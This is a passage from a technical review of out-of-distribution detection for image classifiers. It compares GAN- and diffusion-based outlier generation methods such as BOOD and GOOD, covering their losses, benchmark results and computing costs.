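Other detectors that train on no outliers also do well on average across the test sets. ReAct, which limits unusually large activations inside a trained network, had an FPR95 of 56.09% on CIFAR-100 and 58.08% on ImageNet in the re-test, better than all five older generator-based methods and not far behind ATOL. KNN+, a stronger version of KNN, got 51.75% on CIFAR-100, which beats ATOL with a DCGAN. Zheng and colleagues report that ATOL leads KNN+ by 15 points on this dataset, but that result uses BigGAN.

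Similarly, in open-set recognition, Vaze and colleagues found that simple scores on a strong classifier match or beat several dedicated methods, including Neal and colleagues' counterfactual images, according to a summary in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023).

In their own experiment, the largest logit of an ordinary classifier trained on 20 of TinyImageNet's 200 classes detected the other 180 with an AUROC of 83%. Neal and colleagues' plain classifier, also trained on 20 classes, had scored about 25 points lower, and adding counterfactual images had raised its score by only about one point.

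Improving on a weak ordinary classifier is therefore poor evidence that a generator's outliers are useful. A useful test is to start with a well-trained classifier, use the best available scoring method, and then measure how much training on the generated outliers improves the results.

### Moving a class description across a border

Many recent methods generate outliers with diffusion models instead of GANs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that guide these steps, so a small change to a vector can change the image.

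*BOOD* generates outliers by altering the vector for a known class in four steps:

1. It trains an image encoder so that the features of, say, a cat photograph match the text encoder's vector for "cat". The diffusion model can then take image features as part of its prompt.
2. It moves the features of each training image in small steps that make the correct class less probable, and counts the steps until the predicted class changes. It keeps the 5% of images that need the fewest.
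3. It moves the features of those images across the border between classes and then two steps further.
4. It puts the resulting vector in place of the class name in a prompt such as "a picture of a cat", and Stable Diffusion generates an image from it.

Suppose the features are (0.52, 0.48) and the classifier chooses the class with the larger number. Each step lowers the first number by 0.015 and raises the second by the same amount. After two steps, the features are (0.49, 0.51) and the predicted class has changed. Two more steps give (0.46, 0.54), which becomes part of the prompt.

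However, features that have moved from "cat" towards "dog" may just describe a dog, because the border between two known classes is not the edge of the data. The paper acknowledges that too many steps can lead into another known class, so this method can also produce mistaken outliers.

One of its experiments shows how harmful they can be. The researchers skipped the third step and generated images directly from the selected features, so the images presumably still showed known classes. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 7.83% on CIFAR-100, meaning it nearly always rated outliers as more in-distribution than real data. The full method had an AUROC of 97.42%, which fell to 89.79% when the researchers altered randomly chosen features instead of those nearest a border.

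The full method had an FPR95 of 10.67% on CIFAR-100, compared with 40.31% for DreamOOD, an earlier diffusion method that samples features from low-density regions. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the full method had an FPR95 of 35.37% and DreamOOD 38.76%. On the same subset, ReAct had 41.17% and ordinary training scored by confidence had 48.08%. The large gain on CIFAR-100 may therefore not carry over to larger, more detailed images.

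### An energy loss instead of the uniform target

*BOOD* does not train its classifier to make uniform predictions on outliers. It uses the energy of the logits:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

Large logits give a low energy. Three logits of 0 and three logits of 10 both produce a uniform prediction, but their energies are −1.1 and −11.1. Energy therefore reflects how strong the evidence is for the known classes taken together, which confidence does not capture.

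A small network $\phi$ turns the energy into a score, and a sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability that the input is in-distribution. The classifier trains on its usual loss plus a multiple of

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[\log\sigma(\phi(E(x)))\right]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}\left[\log(1-\sigma(\phi(E(x))))\right]$$

This loss separates data from outliers directly and leaves the classifier free to favour one class on an outlier. Comparisons with BoundaryGAN therefore change both the loss and the source of outliers, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from the diffusion images.

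### Steering the denoising

*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an ordinary prompt that names a known class, such as "hen", and steers the removal of noise instead. (It is unrelated to the detector of the same name with guarantees against attack.) At each step, the diffusion model estimates the finished image. *GOOD* feeds this estimate to an ordinary classifier of the known classes, whose gradient shows how to change the image to raise its energy. A second version uses the gradient to move the image's features farther from those of nearby training images.

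The resulting pictures still resemble hens but have distorted combs, feathers or claws. Weak steering leaves a normal hen, and strong steering produces something too easy to recognise as an outlier. Gao and colleagues therefore combine 23,000 images from 25 settings of the energy version and seven of the distance version, rather than looking for a single best strength.

The energy version shares a weakness with BoundaryGAN, since it steers toward images that already give the existing classifier little evidence for any class. Mixing many steering strengths may reduce the problem, because the classifier should still accept some of the weakly steered images.

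Gao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 17.68% on ImageNet-100, about half of *BOOD*'s, using the same loss. Much of that improvement comes from a new detection score, whose effect the table shows separately.

| Training and score on ImageNet-100 | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, energy score | 48.68% | 89.46% |
| Energy-steered images only, energy score | 32.23% | 92.29% |
| Distance-steered images only, energy score | 32.93% | 91.98% |
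| Both kinds of image, energy score | 30.82% | 92.81% |
| Both kinds of image, new score | 17.70% | 96.28% |

The generated images lowered FPR95 by about 18 points, and the new score lowered it by another 13. The new score adds energy and feature distance, with a weight on the distance of

$$w=1-e^{-a\,KL(q_{\text{test}}\,\|\,q_{\text{in}})}$$

where $q_{\text{test}}$ and $q_{\text{in}}$ are the distributions of feature distances in the test set and in held-out in-distribution data. With $a=1$, a divergence of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.10 and a divergence of 2 gives 0.86. Computing it requires a whole test set, including its outliers. A deployed system that has to judge each input as it arrives can't do this, and if outliers were rare, the weight would be close to zero. For such a system, 30.82% is the better guide. That is still lower than *BOOD*'s 35.37%, by a modest margin.

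On CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 19.50%, but their comparison omits *BOOD*'s 10.67%. The two papers' baseline classifiers, trained without generated outliers, also differ greatly, with FPR95s of 48.31% and about 80%, so neither method is clearly better. The GAN results that Gao and colleagues report on ImageNet-100 are identical to those in *BOOD*, so they are not a second test of BoundaryGAN.

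### Repainting photographs with background objects

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from real photographs. A model that can describe images lists everything in a photograph except its main subject, such as the bamboo, leaves and railing around a panda. Stable Diffusion then repaints the picture with this list as the prompt, keeping the general setting but replacing the panda.

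An ordinary classifier computes the energy of the new picture, and the gradient of that energy is used to adjust the repainting's starting noise. Three rounds of adjustment are enough. Li and colleagues describe this as moving the picture away from its original subject, but the loss they print would lower the picture's energy and so pull it back towards the known classes, possibly because of a sign error.

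The detector is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It compares an image with the names of the known classes and with about 11,000 "negative labels", which are words for other things. If $s$ is the total similarity to the class names and $s^-$ the total similarity to the negative labels, the score is $s/(s+s^-)$. Training increases the similarity between each generated picture and its closest negative label. There is again no uniform target, and the method is closer to adding an extra class split into thousands of named parts.

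On ImageNet, adding generated pictures to the same approach lowered average FPR95 from 25.40% to 14.27%. Pictures generated directly from the negative labels gave 21.93%, so starting from real photographs seems to help. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient adjustment, because the starting point and the prompts also differ.

The method improved detection least on near outliers, the kind it was supposed to help with most. On near outliers from the OpenOOD benchmark, FPR95 fell only from 74.74% to 71.68%, while on far outliers it fell from 25.73% to 17.11%. The method's AUROC on near outliers was 77.55%, below the 82.16% of a conventional classifier trained on all of ImageNet with image augmentation. Generating images close to the data evidently isn't enough to make a detector good at recognising near outliers.

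### The outside data in pre-trained models

The GANs in BoundaryGAN and ConfGAN learn only from the classifier's own training images. Stable Diffusion and CLIP learned from enormous collections of captioned web images, which probably include textures, plants and scenes like those in the test sets. A diffusion method therefore still relies on outside data, which GAN methods were meant to avoid, but it gets that data through a pre-trained model rather than directly from a set of photographs.

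This makes the comparison with BoundaryGAN unequal. Outlier exposure would be a fairer comparison for the diffusion methods because it also uses outside images, but it is missing from the main results of all three diffusion papers. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 39.49% in Zheng and colleagues' tests, while *BOOD* reported 10.67% and Gao and colleagues reported 19.50% for their own methods. The classifiers, scores and test sets differ, so this is only weak evidence that diffusion images may be better than real ones. Training the same classifier once with each kind of image, in equal numbers, would test this directly.

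*BOOD* may perform worse on data that differ greatly from what its pre-trained diffusion model learned. Gao and colleagues expect the variety of their outliers to depend on the diffusion model, and they report that methods of this type have difficulty with textures.

### Computing cost

Zheng and colleagues measured how long each method took per pass through the CIFAR training data.

| Method | Seconds per pass |
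|---|---|
| ATOL | 57 |
| G2D | 73 |
| BoundaryGAN | 107 |
| ConfGAN | 111 |
| ManifoldGAN | 159 |
| CMG | 254 |

Once it has a trained classifier and generator, ATOL needs ten passes, which take just under a minute each. With BigGAN, each pass took 65 seconds, so the better generator added little time at this stage. LogitNorm, which changes how the classifier trains and uses no outliers, took 25 seconds per pass.

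Diffusion methods take hours to run. *BOOD* needed about 16.7 hours in total, including 7.5 to generate 100,000 images and 8.5 to train the detector. Its images also filled 11.7 gigabytes. Gao and colleagues need only 23,000 images, but steering makes each one take about 5.7 times as long to generate. Their generation therefore requires about as much computing as 131,000 unsteered images, roughly 30% more than *BOOD*'s, though they don't have to train a special encoder. For small images, they got better results from a diffusion model that works at 128 by 128 pixels, which needs less than a tenth of the computing.

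These costs arise before deployment. Li and colleagues' detector takes less than two milliseconds longer per image than the same detector without their changes.

### Where GANs remain in use

Recent work on photographs has mostly moved to generators other than GANs, as in the 2026 papers on street scenes and on outliers in a feature space. Researchers still use the uniform-target loss without the GANs it was first paired with, for example in the 2026 plant disease classifier.

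GANs keep an advantage for data unlike anything on the web. For example, the 2025 drone detector learns from GAN-made radio signals. A model trained on captioned photographs is little help in generating such signals, but a GAN can learn from the available recordings alone.

GANs are also fast enough to train alongside a classifier. A GAN produces an image in one pass, while a diffusion model needs many (20 in Li and colleagues' method). *BOOD* and Gao and colleagues therefore generate all their outliers before the detector's training begins, and those outliers don't change as the detector improves. ConfGAN's generator can keep adapting its outliers to the classifier's current mistakes.
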